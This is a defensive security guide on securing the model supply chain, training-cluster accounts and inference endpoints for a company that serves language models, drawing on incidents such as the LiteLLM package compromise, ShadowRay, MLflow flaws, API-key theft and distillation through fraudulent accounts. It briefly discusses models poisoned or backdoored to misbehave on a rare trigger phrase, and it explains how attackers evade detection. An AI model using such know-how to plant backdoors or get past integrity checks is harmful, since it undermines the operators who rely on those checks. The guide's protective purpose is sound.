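The example company first downloads the 8-billion-parameter model to a quarantine area that no training or serving node can read. The download tool specifies an exact revision, because the latest one can change. Who owns the account name also matters, because attackers register names that resemble well-known ones. If a hub lets someone take over a deleted account's name, every script that still uses that name will fetch the new owner's files. Once the company has verified its own copy, its servers should load that copy and never contact the hub.

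The company then scans the whole repository, including any Python files. It should inspect each file to determine its format, since its extension may be wrong. Qin and colleagues found that 580 of 1,266 files with suspicious extensions and no valid scan result didn't need pickle.

If the publisher offers a safetensors version, the company downloads only that version. Kellas and colleagues note that publishers who convert a model often keep the old pickle for compatibility, so a tool that downloads the entire repository gets both. If the publisher offers only a pickle, the company has to convert it. Conversion normally means loading the pickle, which would run any malicious code in it. Engineers should therefore convert the file on a temporary virtual machine with no network connection and no credentials, copy out only the new file, and delete the machine.

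Hostile code on the machine that writes a model's safetensors file could alter the weights before saving them. A separate clean machine should check that the file is valid safetensors and that its arrays have the expected names and shapes, then run the company's usual quality tests. These tests may well miss a model trained to misbehave only on a rare phrase.

The company next computes a hash of every file, typically with SHA-256, which produces a 256-bit value from a file of any size. Changing one weight changes the hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a different file with the same hash. Converting a model to another format also changes the hash, so the record needs both the publisher's original hash and the new one.

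Hashing large models takes noticeable time. At 1 GB per second, the 16 GB model takes 16 seconds and the company's own 140 GB model takes 140 seconds. If the company splits the larger model into 28 files of 5 GB and hashes eight at a time, hashing takes four rounds of five seconds, or 20 seconds, provided the storage can keep up.

RAND, an American research institute, recommends hashes, checksums and digital signatures for model weights, along with a central inventory of models in production. It lists model poisoning among the threats these integrity checks mitigate. However, the checks detect only changes made after the hash was computed, so a model poisoned during training would still pass.

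### Signing the model

A hash stored in the registry doesn't protect against someone who can change both the weights and the registry entry. To make such tampering harder, the company signs the hashes with a private key held outside the registry, and servers check the signature with the matching public key. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) considers signing especially important because the team that trains a foundation model usually isn't the team that deploys it.

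OpenSSF's working group on AI developed a tool and a format for signing models. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced the tool in April, and *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) set out the format in June. The projects' leaders work at Google, NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer.

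The tool first writes a manifest, a list of the model's files with a hash for each. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* describes the same step. A single signature covers the whole manifest, so it can protect the weights, configuration, datasets and tokenizer (the component that cuts text into tokens). Verification fails even if someone replaces only the tokenizer. The signature is stored in a separate file, so signing doesn't alter the model, and the format works for models of any type or size. A company can sign with its existing certificates, with a bare key pair, or through Sigstore, which can tie a signature to a login identity so that nobody has to store a long-lived key.

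There is little evidence of adoption. Google (2025) planned to build signing into machine-learning frameworks and the upload process of model hubs, and to extend it to datasets. But in their June introduction, Maruseac and colleagues named no hub that required signatures, and Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025) was still labelled "Alpha" that October, despite its version number. The example company should expect to download unsigned models and sign them itself after completing its checks.

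A valid signature proves that someone with the signing key signed these exact files. It doesn't prove that the files are harmless, that the training data was clean or that the licence is genuine. A signed pickle can run code just as an unsigned one can. Signatures made with a stolen key also verify. An old version with a known fault keeps its valid signature, so an attacker who can't forge signatures may still be able to put that version back into service.

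### Approval, loading and withdrawal

Because a signature remains valid, the company needs a separate approval status that it can change. Someone other than the engineer who requested the model should review the record, the scan results and the tests, and then approve the version for a stated purpose. An abuse filter approved for screening requests would need separate approval before the company used it to write answers to customers. The registry must also restrict who can change the status.

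When a serving process starts, it verifies the signature, compares the hash of each file with the manifest, and queries the registry to confirm that the version is still approved. If any check fails, it must not load the model. Logging a warning is not enough, because the server would already be answering customers by the time anyone read it. The process should also read the weights from the copy it checked. If it checks files on shared storage and then opens them again, someone could replace them in between.

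If servers can't start new copies of a model without checking the registry, a registry outage during a traffic peak also disrupts service for customers. The company can reduce this risk by letting servers use a recent signed list of approved versions for, say, an hour, but a withdrawn model could still start during that hour.

A withdrawn model must also be removed from servers that are already running, because they keep its weights in memory after the registry changes. The company uses the "model loaded" field to find these servers, sends new requests elsewhere and restarts them. It then uses the "base model" links to find any versions fine-tuned from the withdrawn one. Safeguard 2.3 calls for a monthly review of unauthorised software, which is acceptable for an outdated model but too slow for a malicious one.

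### Compromised packages

A clean, signed model can still run inside a compromised program. LiteLLM is a Python package that gives programs a common interface to many model providers, and companies also use it as a gateway. On 24 March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of it, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, on the Python Package Index (PyPI), the public repository where most Python programs get their libraries. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the malware collected cloud credentials, SSH keys, Kubernetes tokens and database passwords, and sent them to a server that did not belong to LiteLLM.

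The LiteLLM team believes that the attack began with Trivy, a security scanner used in its build process. Datadog Security Labs' *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) links the attack to a campaign that started with the compromise of Trivy on 19 March and reached telnyx, another Python package, on 27 March. The attackers apparently uploaded their versions directly to PyPI without changing LiteLLM's public source code, so a developer who reviewed that code before installing the package would have found nothing wrong.

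PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts more than 119,000 downloads of the malicious versions in 2 hours and 32 minutes. The first user report came after 1 hour and 19 minutes, and PyPI quarantined the package 1 hour and 12 minutes later. LiteLLM gives the exposure as about 40 minutes, which is hard to reconcile with the download count. At the usual rate of about 1,700 installs a minute, there would be only 68,000 installs of all versions combined in 40 minutes, and about 258,000 in 152 minutes. The 119,000 malicious downloads are 46% of the larger total, in line with PyPI's estimate that 40–50% of installs took whatever version was latest. The number of affected machines is unknown, since one machine can download a package many times.

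Safeguard 16.4's monthly check would almost certainly have missed the LiteLLM attack while it was under way, because the exposure lasted only 2.53 hours. A check at a random moment in a 30-day month has a 0.35% chance of falling within that period. The inventory is more useful afterwards, when the company needs to know which containers include version 1.82.7 and which credentials they held. LiteLLM published scripts that search build logs for the affected versions, but a company with a bill of materials for every container could look up which containers include them.

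Under Safeguard 16.5, components should be both "up-to-date" and trusted, but in this case the newest version was dangerous. PyPI recommends lock files, which fix the version and hash of every package, and a "cooldown" that makes the installer ignore releases less than, say, three days old. Either would have protected most users. LiteLLM reports that its official container image was not affected because it used fixed versions. A cooldown also delays security fixes, so the company needs a way to install urgent patches sooner.

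After the attack, LiteLLM compared its releases from 1.78.0 to 1.82.6 with the corresponding source code and confirmed that they were clean. The example company couldn't check its weights this way, because it would have to repeat the whole training run, and small differences in the order of GPU calculations would probably produce slightly different weights. It has to rely on records made during training instead.

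Similar attacks have continued. Another *Security Update* from LiteLLM (2026) reports that on 11 May 2026, researchers at Aikido Security discovered malicious versions of more than 170 packages on npm, the main JavaScript package registry, and of two on PyPI. One of the PyPI packages was mistralai, the client library of the AI company Mistral. Its malware ran as soon as a program imported the package, regardless of which model the program then used.

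## Accounts and permissions on training clusters and registries

The malicious LiteLLM releases stole credentials from the machines that installed them. How much a thief can do with a stolen credential depends on the account's permissions and how long the credential keeps working. CIS covers accounts in Control 5 and their permissions in Control 6.

### What Controls 5 and 6 require

The two Controls contain 14 safeguards, nine of them in IG1.

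| Group | Control 5, Account Management | Control 6, Access Control Management |
|---|---|---|
| IG1 | A list of all accounts, checked quarterly (5.1); unique passwords (5.2); disabling accounts after 45 days without use (5.3); separate administrator accounts (5.4) | Processes for granting (6.1) and revoking access (6.2); multi-factor login for exposed applications (6.3), remote access (6.4) and administrators (6.5) |
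| IG2 adds | A list of service accounts, checked quarterly (5.5); central account management (5.6) | A list of the systems that check identities and permissions (6.6); central access control (6.7) |
| IG3 adds | Nothing | Role-based access control, reviewed yearly (6.8) |

Multi-factor login adds a second proof of identity, such as a code from an app, to the password. Under role-based access control, a company writes down which rights each role needs and gives people roles instead of individual permissions.

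A company in IG1 must include service accounts in its account inventory under Safeguard 5.1, even though the dedicated service-account inventory (5.5) starts only at IG2. But the fields required by 5.1 are a person's name, username, department, and start and stop dates, which suit an employee better than a service account. Safeguard 5.5 adds a department owner, a review date and a purpose. Without those, it is hard to tell whether an account named "train-03" should still exist. CIS notes that teams often share service accounts, and that some are discovered only in an audit.

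Role-based access control (6.8) isn't required until IG3, which is a bigger problem. A small company with a valuable model can meet every safeguard in IG1 and IG2 without writing down what researchers and release engineers may each do. Safeguard 3.3 requires it to limit access to data, but promoting a model in the registry or submitting a job as another team isn't clearly access to data. A company that trains models should adopt 6.8 whatever its implementation group.

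Reviewers also need to interpret the quarterly review differently. If each of the example company's 300 short jobs a day had its own account, there would be 27,000 new accounts in 90 days, too many to review. Reviewers can instead check the few dozen job templates that determine each account's permissions, while the orchestrator deletes every account when its job ends.

### From the researcher's login to the registry

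When a researcher at the example company fine-tunes the model on a new dataset, the job uses five identities before the result reaches the registry: the researcher, a notebook, an orchestrator account, a storage credential and a registry token. Permissions can widen at each step.

The researcher logs in through single sign-on, a service that handles login for many applications, and confirms with a second factor. Administrators need stronger authentication, and CIS advises against text-message codes and simple push prompts for privileged accounts. It also mentions tools that issue a new one-time password for each use.

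A notebook runs code with the researcher's rights. Nobody is present to confirm a second factor each time the code reads a file, so researchers often paste a permanent storage key into the notebook. Anyone who opens a saved copy gets the key and can use it without the researcher's password or phone. FINOS, a foundation for open-source software in finance, lists controls for notebook environments, including multi-factor login, approved images, no public network address, no root access, no file downloads and no terminal. Disabling the terminal is probably the least effective of these, because a notebook cell can usually run the same system commands.

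Next, the researcher submits a job to the orchestrator. Slurm normally runs the job as the researcher's own Unix account, so the job can read every file the researcher can, although it may need only one dataset. Kubernetes runs the job under a service account. Anyone who is allowed to create containers in a namespace, a named division of the cluster, can normally run them under any service account in that namespace. If the release pipeline's account is in the same namespace as the research jobs, a researcher can start a job with release rights. The company should give the pipeline its own namespace.

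Containers make this worse when they run as root, the account with full control of a Unix system. Many shared file systems trust the numeric user ID that a node sends with each request, so a process that can choose its own ID may be able to read other people's files. The orchestrator can refuse containers that run as root, or map root to an unprivileged account outside the container.

Operators can isolate jobs from one another even when strangers write the code. In *Your Space is My Zone*, Gu, Pu and colleagues (2026) examined Hugging Face, Replicate and ModelScope, three platforms that host other people's AI applications on Kubernetes. They tested for exposed service-account tokens, insecure file mounts and failures of network isolation between applications, and found none. Isolation between users of the same application was weak, because their requests could share a container and the platforms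 did not clean up temporary files between sessions.

A fine-tuning job needs a storage credential, and in many clusters that credential gives access to a whole storage area. The job only has to read one dataset and write to one folder. If it can write anywhere, a mistake in a path can destroy another team's checkpoints, and an intruder could plant a malicious pickle checkpoint.

Finally, the job uses a token to add the new model to the registry. If the token also permits approval, the job can promote its own output. Service accounts that can write to many people's repositories are especially attractive to attackers. Gu and colleagues describe a flaw in Hugging Face's official model-conversion application that let attackers impersonate the conversion bot and so change repositories they had no rights to.

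### A permission table for the example company

The company can stop access from widening this way by giving each kind of job its own identity, with permissions that don't depend on who submitted it. The orchestrator still records the submitter as the job's owner.

| Identity | Read training data | Write checkpoints | Promote a model | Read production weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | Datasets for own projects | Only through a job | No, but may request it | No |
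| Training job | Datasets named in the job | Its own run's folder | No, but may add a candidate | Only a version approved as its starting point |
| Evaluation job | Test sets only | No | No, but may add test results | No, only the candidate |
| Release pipeline | No | No | Yes, once a second person approves | Yes, to sign and copy them |
| Serving software | No | No | No | Only the approved version it serves |
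| Administrator | In an emergency | In an emergency | No | In an emergency |

Barring researchers from production weights does little if they can still open the last checkpoint of the training run that produced the model. The company could move that checkpoint to storage they can't access when it promotes the model to production. Researchers would then have to investigate customers' complaints through jobs that return measurements but not weights, which would slow them down. The delay is probably worth accepting for a model that earns most of the company's income.

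The evaluation job reads only a candidate model, but that model may be in production a day later. The job therefore needs as much protection as a production server, and it usually has no reason to connect to the internet.

For administrators, the table describes a policy more than a technical limit, because someone with root on a serving node can read the weights from its memory, whatever the registry permits. Separate administrator accounts (5.4) make it less likely that an attacker who takes over an everyday account gains administrator access, but they don't limit what administrators can do. The company can assign the orchestrator and the registry to different administrators, make emergency access expire after a few hours, and record each use. With only a handful of engineers, it may have to combine some roles, but the person who requests a model's promotion should still not be the one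 who approves it.

### How long an unwanted credential survives

If a company reviews accounts every R days, a credential that should have been revoked earlier, such as when a project closed, can stay valid unnoticed until the next review. If it should have been revoked at a random time between reviews, it stays valid for up to R days too long, and R/2 on average. Similarly, if a thief copies a token at a random time before it expires, the thief can use it for half the token's lifetime on average.

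| What ends the credential | Longest survival | Average survival |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly review of permissions (6.8) | 365 days | 182.5 days |
| Quarterly review of accounts (5.1, 5.5) | About 90 days | 45 days |
| Dormancy rule (5.3), nobody uses it | 45 days after last use | 45 days after last use |
| Dormancy rule (5.3), someone uses it | No limit | No limit |
| Expiry after a day | 24 hours | 12 hours |
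| Expiry after an hour | 60 minutes | 30 minutes |

The figures for reviews assume that the reviewer recognises the problem, which is optimistic for a service account without a stated purpose.

The rule that disables accounts after 45 days without use works well for the accounts of people who have left. It never disables an account that someone is actively misusing, because each use restarts the 45 days. A forgotten script that runs every night also keeps its account enabled. The rule can also disable an account the company needs, such as one used by a release pipeline that runs once a quarter.

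Safeguard 6.2 calls for disabling a departing person's accounts "immediately upon termination". The company can do this with one change in its central directory, but the change may not affect storage keys in the person's notebooks, SSH keys on individual nodes, or jobs already running. Tokens can also remain valid after the change, because some systems check only a token's signature and expiry date, not whether its holder still has access. Gu and colleagues found such a flaw at Hugging Face, where access tokens for a hosted application still worked after the application changed owner.

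Instead of a permanent key, an orchestrator can give a job a workload token that expires within an hour. In Kubernetes, each container receives a signed token that identifies its service account. The job sends the token to the cloud provider's identity service, which checks the signature and returns a temporary storage credential. Kubernetes replaces the token before it expires, so even a three-week training run can use hourly tokens. If the identity service fails for longer than an hour, the job can't save checkpoints, so the training program should keep running and retry the save.

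A copied one-hour token works for half an hour on average, compared with 1,080 hours for a key that only a quarterly review would find. However, an intruder who controls the job can keep collecting new tokens until the job ends. Half an hour may also be long enough to steal the example company's 140 GB of weights, since copying them at 1 gigabit per second takes about 19 minutes. The permission table is therefore still needed even when tokens are short-lived. Short lifetimes help most with keys that people leave in code, images and old notebooks, where a thief may find them months later.

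### Leaked credentials

Credentials that leak into public code often keep working for much longer than a quarter. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) reports that when leaked credentials that had worked in 2022 were retested, nearly 70% still worked in January 2025 and over 64% a year later. Owners disabled only about one in twelve of the remaining credentials during that year. At that rate, it would take more than seven years for half of the rest to stop working. GitGuardian sells tools for finding leaked credentials, and its sample excludes those that careful owners revoked before the first test. But it plausibly explains that a credential ends up in build systems, container images and several repositories, and teams leave it alone because they fear breaking something.

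GitGuardian found 1,275,105 leaked credentials for AI services in 2025, 81% more than in 2024. It added 105 detectors that year, many of them for AI services, so part of the increase reflects better detection. Many of these credentials are presumably customers' API keys for model providers, which would not give access to a training cluster. Leaks of keys for Weights & Biases, a service that logs metrics from training jobs, rose by 114%.

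Private storage is no safer for credentials than public storage, since GitGuardian found at least one credential in 32.2% of the internal repositories it monitored and in 5.6% of the public ones. It also scanned Docker registries left open to the internet and found credentials in 18% of the images. About 15% of those credentials still worked. If an engineer builds a storage key into a training image, the orchestrator copies that key to every node that runs the image.

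A secret store keeps credentials out of code and images by passing them to a program when it starts, but it can't prevent the program from printing them. Among 972,546 hosted applications, Gu and colleagues flagged 936 that followed the platform's instructions for storing secrets but potentially leaked them through public logs. Manual checks of a sample confirmed many of the leaks. Training jobs often print their full configuration at the start, in logs that other team members read.

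The cloud security company Wiz examined the 50 companies on Forbes's list of leading private AI firms and found that 65% had exposed working credentials on GitHub, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *65% of Leading AI Companies Found With Verified Secrets Leaks*. One company that leaked credentials had only 14 members and no public repositories, while another with 60 public repositories had no leaks. Wiz warned that the credentials could expose training data and private models, according to SecurityWeek's *Many Forbes AI 50 Companies Leak Secrets on GitHub*. The study doesn't establish how many of the credentials attackers used.

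### Ray clusters without a login

Some attackers need no credential. Ray is an open-source framework that spreads Python programs over many machines. For years, anyone who could reach a Ray cluster's job interface could run code on the cluster. Ray's developers disputed that this was a vulnerability, because they intended Ray for tightly controlled networks.

In March 2024 the security company Oligo disclosed ShadowRay, a campaign in which attackers used exposed Ray clusters to mine cryptocurrency and steal credentials and data. *ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025) describes a second campaign by different attackers. Oligo discovered it in early November 2025, but it may have begun in September 2024. The attackers submitted jobs without logging in, then used Ray's scheduler to run their program on every node. They also searched for cloud credentials and installed their own SSH keys,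 so closing the job interface afterwards would not have shut them out.

They also tried to stay unnoticed. Their program took only about 60% of a cluster's processors, and on one cluster Ray reported no GPU use while the miner occupied 23.9 GB of GPU memory. The inventory's check for busy GPUs without a recorded job could have exposed the miner. The attackers sought out A100 GPUs, which Lumelsky and Elbaz say rent for $3 to $4 an hour each, so 512 of them would cost roughly $1,500 to $2,000 an hour.

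Lumelsky and Elbaz report more than 230,000 Ray servers exposed to the internet, compared with a few thousand at the time of the first campaign. They confirmed only a portion of these servers as vulnerable or compromised, and some were decoys. Their charts use Shodan data, so better coverage may explain part of the growth, as it probably does for Ollama.

CIS wrote Controls 5 and 6 for software that has a login. A quarterly review of accounts would have found nothing wrong on these clusters, because the attackers didn't use an account. Safeguards 6.3 and 6.5 require multi-factor login only "where supported", so a company could run a Ray cluster with no login and still claim to meet both. It should instead treat a missing login as a reason to put the software behind a proxy that has one.

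Ray's *Token Authentication* describes the built-in authentication added in version 2.52 as off by default. According to Ray's later documentation, it is on by default for local clusters from version 2.59 and for all clusters from 2.61. Upgrading to 2.59 therefore doesn't by itself protect a multi-machine cluster.

Ray's login relies on one token that every node and user of the cluster shares. According to Ray's security notes, the token doesn't expire, and by default Ray stores it as plain text in the user's home directory. Where home directories are on a shared file system, one wrong file permission exposes the token to everybody. Because everyone uses the same token, the cluster can't use it to tell researchers apart. To shut out one person, the company has to restart the cluster with a new token and distribute it to everyone else, which interrupts any training run.

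Role-based authentication is a better option on Kubernetes. Ray's instructions describe how to give each user a separate service account with write access to one named cluster, and an administrator can withdraw that access without changing anyone else's. *KubeRay v1.7*, from Ray's developer Anyscale, lists this method among the recent additions to KubeRay, the software that runs Ray on Kubernetes.

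### Default passwords and open routes in MLflow

MLflow is an open-source program that many teams use to track experiments and as a model registry. Its login is off unless an administrator turns it on when starting the server. Until a recent fix, even a server with the login on could have a publicly known administrator password. Zero Day Initiative's *MLflow Use of Default Password Authentication Bypass Vulnerability* (2026) describes default credentials in a configuration file that an attacker could use to run code as the administrator. A researcher reported the flaw in October 2025, and the advisory and an update were released in February 2026. Safeguard 4.7, which is part of IG1, already covers default accounts, and a company that had changed or disabled the default account on installation would not have had to wait for the update.

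INCIBE's *CVE-2026-0545* (2026), an entry in the vulnerability database of Spain's cybersecurity institute, describes MLflow job-management endpoints that required no credentials even with login enabled, so changing the password did not protect them. If the administrator had enabled job execution and permitted at least one job function, anyone on the network could submit, read and cancel jobs. On 7 April, four days after the disclosure, Snyk's *Missing Authentication for Critical Function Affecting mlflow package* (2026) listed no fixed version.

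Safe Security's *CVE-2026-2652* (2026) describes a related authentication bypass, published on 15 May. It affected MLflow 3.9.0 and earlier when login was enabled and the server ran in one common mode, and version 3.10.0 fixed it. CrowdSec's *CVE-2026-2652 MLflow Authentication Bypass* links these flaws and attributes them to an interface that has grown faster than its access control.

An auditor who checked only the configuration of such a server would have seen a login and recorded safeguard 6.7 as met. The example company should test its registry from outside. After each upgrade, a script can call every address without credentials, then with a read-only account, and raise an alarm if either attempt changes anything or returns data it should not. The script needs to get the full list of addresses from the server itself, because the published documentation may omit the newest ones.

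## Access control for inference endpoints

The example company can keep its registry and orchestrator off the internet, so most attackers can't reach a faulty login there. It can't do the same with the inference endpoint, because paying customers need to reach it. Most requests come from customers' programs, and each one uses GPU time, which costs money.

### The path of one request

Suppose a customer's program asks a company's language model to summarize a contract. The request first reaches a firewall, which should pass outside traffic only to the gateway. The serving nodes should accept prompts only from the gateway. If they also accept prompts from the rest of the internal network, anyone who gains access to that network can skip every check after the firewall.

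The gateway then reads the customer's API key, a long random string that the company issued. It should store only a hash of each key, so that a thief who copies its database can't use the contents to send requests. To identify the account, the gateway hashes the key it received and looks up that hash. A busy gateway usually keeps recent lookups in memory, and if it keeps them for five minutes, a revoked key can still work for that long.

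The gateway checks whether the account may use the model named in the request. A customer who pays for a small model shouldn't get answers from the large one, or from an unreleased version in testing. *CIS Safeguards for AI Tooling*, an anonymous implementation guide, quotes the Companion Guide as requiring "deterministic application logic external to the model" for authorisation. A table lookup in the gateway meets that requirement.

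The gateway must also limit how much each account can use. A common rate limiter gives each account an allowance of up to B requests, which refills at r requests per second. An account can send at most B + rt requests in any period of t seconds, so with B = 20 and r = 1 it can send at most 80 in one minute. All copies of the gateway must share one counter, because four copies that count separately would let through four times as many requests.

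The number of requests is a poor measure of cost, because one request may produce a single word and another several long answers. The company should therefore also limit the amount of text. To enforce a spending limit without knowing an answer's length in advance, the gateway can reserve the price of the longest answer allowed before passing the request to the serving software, then release the difference after the answer is complete. The serving software should still reject inputs that are too large or malformed.

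| Step | Nearest safeguard | Group | What the safeguard leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network admission | 4.4, a firewall on servers | IG1 | Which traffic to allow |
| Gateway | 13.10, application layer filtering | IG3 | Whether the gateway authenticates callers |
| Key or token check | 6.3, multi-factor login for exposed applications | IG1 | How a program should prove its identity |
| Key or token check | 6.7, central access control | IG2 | Customers, who are not in the staff directory |
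| Permission for one model | 16.10, least privilege and a check on every operation | IG2 | Which models an account may use |
| Rate limit | None | – | – |
| Spending limit | None | – | – |
| Serving software | 16.10, checks on the size, type and range of inputs | IG2 | Whether the request came through the gateway |

A company in IG1 needs only the firewall and multi-factor login from this table, and CIS qualifies both with "where supported". A gateway first appears at IG3, as one of three examples of application layer filtering. That is too late for a company of any size that sells access to a model. RAND's *Baseline Security Controls* includes gateways, network segmentation and a unique token for each application in its measures for AI products offered to outside users.

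Safeguard 6.7 calls for a directory or single sign-on service, which suits staff. For customers, a company can reasonably meet the safeguard's purpose by managing the keys for all endpoints in one service. It can then revoke a key everywhere at once, which would be much harder if keys were configured separately on each server.

The CIS Controls have no safeguard that limits how many requests an account may send or how much it may spend. This is presumably because an extra request from a logged-in user costs almost nothing in most office software.

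### Multi-factor login and API keys

The multi-factor login in Safeguard 6.3 works for the website where a customer's employee creates an API key, because the employee can confirm the login on a phone. Once the employee copies the key into a program, the program sends requests with only the key, perhaps thousands of times a day, and nobody is present to confirm them.

Giving the program a second secret wouldn't help much, because the program would normally keep both secrets in the same configuration file or secret store, where a thief could copy them together. A phone works as a second factor for a person because a thief who gets the password usually doesn't get the phone.

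Safeguard 6.3 requires multi-factor authentication only "where supported", and the endpoint doesn't support it. An auditor could therefore find 6.3 satisfied on an endpoint that accepts one secret, valid for years, from any address. Safeguard 5.2 doesn't solve this problem. It recommends at least 14 characters for passwords used without a second factor, and a typical API key is already far longer, but length doesn't stop thieves from copying keys from code, logs and infected machines.

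The quarterly review of service accounts (5.5) also doesn't cover most of these keys, because they belong to programs at other companies. The example company can see when a customer last used a key, but it can't tell whether the customer still needs it.

### Substitutes for a second factor

A company can make a stolen credential less useful in several ways, which fail in different circumstances.

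| Measure | When a copied credential still works | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Short-lived token | Until the token expires | The program needs another credential to get new tokens |
| Mutual TLS | When the thief also has the private key | Issuing and renewing certificates for every customer |
| Address restriction | From the customer's own addresses | Customers whose addresses change |
| Key limited to one model | Always, but only for that model | Customers have more keys to manage |

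Short-lived tokens work best when the customer's cloud provider can attest to the program's identity, as a cluster does for its jobs, because the program then needs no permanent secret. Otherwise, the program must store a long-lived secret and exchange it for tokens, so anyone who steals the secret can get tokens too. The exchange still helps somewhat, because the program sends the secret only to the token service, which keeps it out of the logs of the proxies that handle prompts.

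TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic, normally requires only the server to prove its identity with a certificate. In mutual TLS the client does so too, by signing part of the exchange with a private key that it never sends, so someone who records the traffic learns nothing they can reuse. An intruder on the client machine can copy a private key stored as an ordinary file, but keeping it in a hardware security chip can prevent this. Mutual TLS is easiest to run between the gateway and the serving software, where the company controls both ends.

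Accepting requests only from approved addresses makes a key leaked in public code almost useless to a stranger. It does little against an intruder inside the customer's own systems, who may be able to send requests from an approved address. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) describes a campaign in which attackers broke into an organisation's cloud infrastructure and then used AI agents to compromise thousands of credentials in under six hours. That speed leaves little time for staff to revoke keys by hand.

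Limiting a key to one model reduces what a thief gets, though it doesn't prevent theft. A key for a small abuse filter is worth much less than a key for every model the customer uses. If each application has its own key, the customer can also tell which application leaked a stolen key.

A sensible default for the example company would be one key per application, limited to one model, with a spending cap and an expiry date. Customers with fixed IP addresses should restrict their keys to those addresses. The company could require short-lived tokens from its largest customers, because their keys would do the most damage if stolen.

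### The interface that loads models

Besides answering prompts, serving software can often load and unload models or attach small sets of extra weights that change a model's behaviour. Ollama accepts prompts and commands to download or delete models on the same port. The Triton server also accepts both kinds of request on one port, but by default it refuses commands to load or unload models while it is running. Rapid7 found traces of intruders on more than half of the open Ollama servers it scanned. The intruders could add models because nothing separated model management from prompting.

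A stolen customer key lets a thief spend one customer's money, but anyone who can load and unload models can change or stop the answers to all of the example company's 10 million daily requests. If the serving software accepts pickle files, loading a model can also run code on the node. The SANS Institute's *Critical AI Security Guidelines* warns of "untold damage" if an unauthorised person can replace or modify a deployed model.

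Loading a model is an administrative task, so the CIS safeguards for administrative access apply to it. IG1 includes dedicated administrator accounts (5.4), multi-factor login for administrators (6.5) and encrypted management connections (4.6). IG3 adds separate machines for administrative work, with no internet access (12.8). The company has to apply these safeguards to the management interface deliberately, because an auditor who sees one program on one port may classify all of it as a customer application.

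The company should put the management interface on a separate port or address that the gateway never forwards to. If the serving software can't put management requests on a separate port or address, the gateway should forward only the few paths used for prompts and reject everything else. A list of forbidden paths is riskier because an update may add a management command that isn't on it.

Normally, the release pipeline loads models. It is a program and can't use a second factor, so the human check has to come earlier, when someone approves the version in the registry. The pipeline can then use a short-lived token that only allows it to load approved versions. Engineers who need the interface in an emergency should log in with a second factor from an administrative machine.

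### Stolen model access and its resale

Security companies call the theft of access to language models LLMjacking. According to *LLMjacking — How AI API Key Theft Works and How to Prevent It*, a post on DEV Community, the security company Sysdig first documented it in May 2024. In January 2025 Microsoft went to court against a group known as Storm-2139, which had stolen access on a large scale across several providers.

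Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' security research team, reports that thieves get keys from badly secured file shares and code repositories and, more recently, through malicious npm packages that copy themselves into other packages a developer publishes. It expects the credentials stolen in these attacks to supply resellers for years.

A stolen API key can lead to large losses quickly. *Google's $82,000 Wake-Up Call* (The Daily Perspective, 2026) describes a three-person startup in Mexico that was billed $82,314 after someone used its stolen Gemini key for 48 hours in February 2026. For larger victims, *LLMjacking* (David, 2026) relays figures from Google of over $100,000 in fraudulent charges in one day and up to $1 million in total before the victim cut off access. These are the worst cases, and they don't show what a typical theft costs. Truffle Security, which searches for leaked credentials,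 found 2,863 working Google keys exposed online.

A spending cap of $500 a day would have prevented most of the startup's loss, limiting it to $1,000, or $1,500 if the 48 hours touched three calendar days. But the cap needs current billing data. If the data arrived four hours late, a thief spending at the same rate as in this theft could spend about $6,900 before the cap took effect.

Thieves earn a steady income by reselling stolen access. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) describes underground markets for language-model credentials. According to David, a service called Jet Night sells unlimited use for about $60 a month, and Google believes it runs on stolen keys.

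Some resellers of model access need no keys because they find servers that don't require a login. *Operation Bizarre Bazaar* (Cohen and Fogel, 2026) reports 35,000 attack sessions between December 2025 and January 2026 on decoy servers run by the authors' company, Pillar Security. According to the report, bots scanned the internet for servers, a second system tested them within two to eight hours on average, and a marketplace sold access to models from more than 30 providers at discounts of 40–60%. The session count covers attempts, many of which may have been simple probes. Pillar sells protection against such attacks, but its advice to require authentication, limit request rates and cap usage is sound and mostly easy to follow.

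Unit 42 reports that "transfer stations", proxies that resell model access, can make tens of millions of calls a day and run up hundreds of thousands of dollars in fees. One of these proxies could exceed the example company's entire traffic.

### Distillation through fraudulent accounts

Some buyers want a model's answers in bulk to train a model of their own, a technique called distillation. Developers routinely use it to make smaller versions of their own models, but a competitor can also use it on someone else's model without access to its weights.

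Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) attributes three distillation campaigns to Chinese AI companies. Together, the campaigns produced over 16 million exchanges with Anthropic's Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

| Company | Exchanges | What it sought, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, alternatives to politically sensitive queries |
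| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, data analysis, computer use, vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding by agents, tool use |

DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent synchronised traffic with identical patterns. Some of its prompts asked Claude to write out, step by step, the reasoning behind a finished answer, which would make good training data. Moonshot used hundreds of accounts of several types, which made its campaign harder to recognise as one operation. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

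Anthropic doesn't sell access in China, so the companies went through resellers. One reseller's network managed more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation traffic with ordinary customers' requests. When Anthropic banned an account, the network replaced it.

A permission check can't stop an account holder from breaking the rules by giving a false identity and using the model's answers to train a competing model. The gateway verifies that the key is genuine, the account is active, the account may use the model, and its usage is within the limit. A fraudulent account in good standing passes all four checks, and the gateway has no record of the false identity or of how the answers are used. A second authentication factor wouldn't help, since whoever opened the account would also have the phone.

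Anthropic identified the campaigns by comparing accounts, because a prompt asking for careful data analysis looks harmless until hundreds of coordinated accounts send tens of thousands of variations of it. It attributed the campaigns using network addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, information from other companies. Anthropic gives totals and examples but not the underlying logs, and it has an interest in the conclusion because it uses the findings to argue for export controls.

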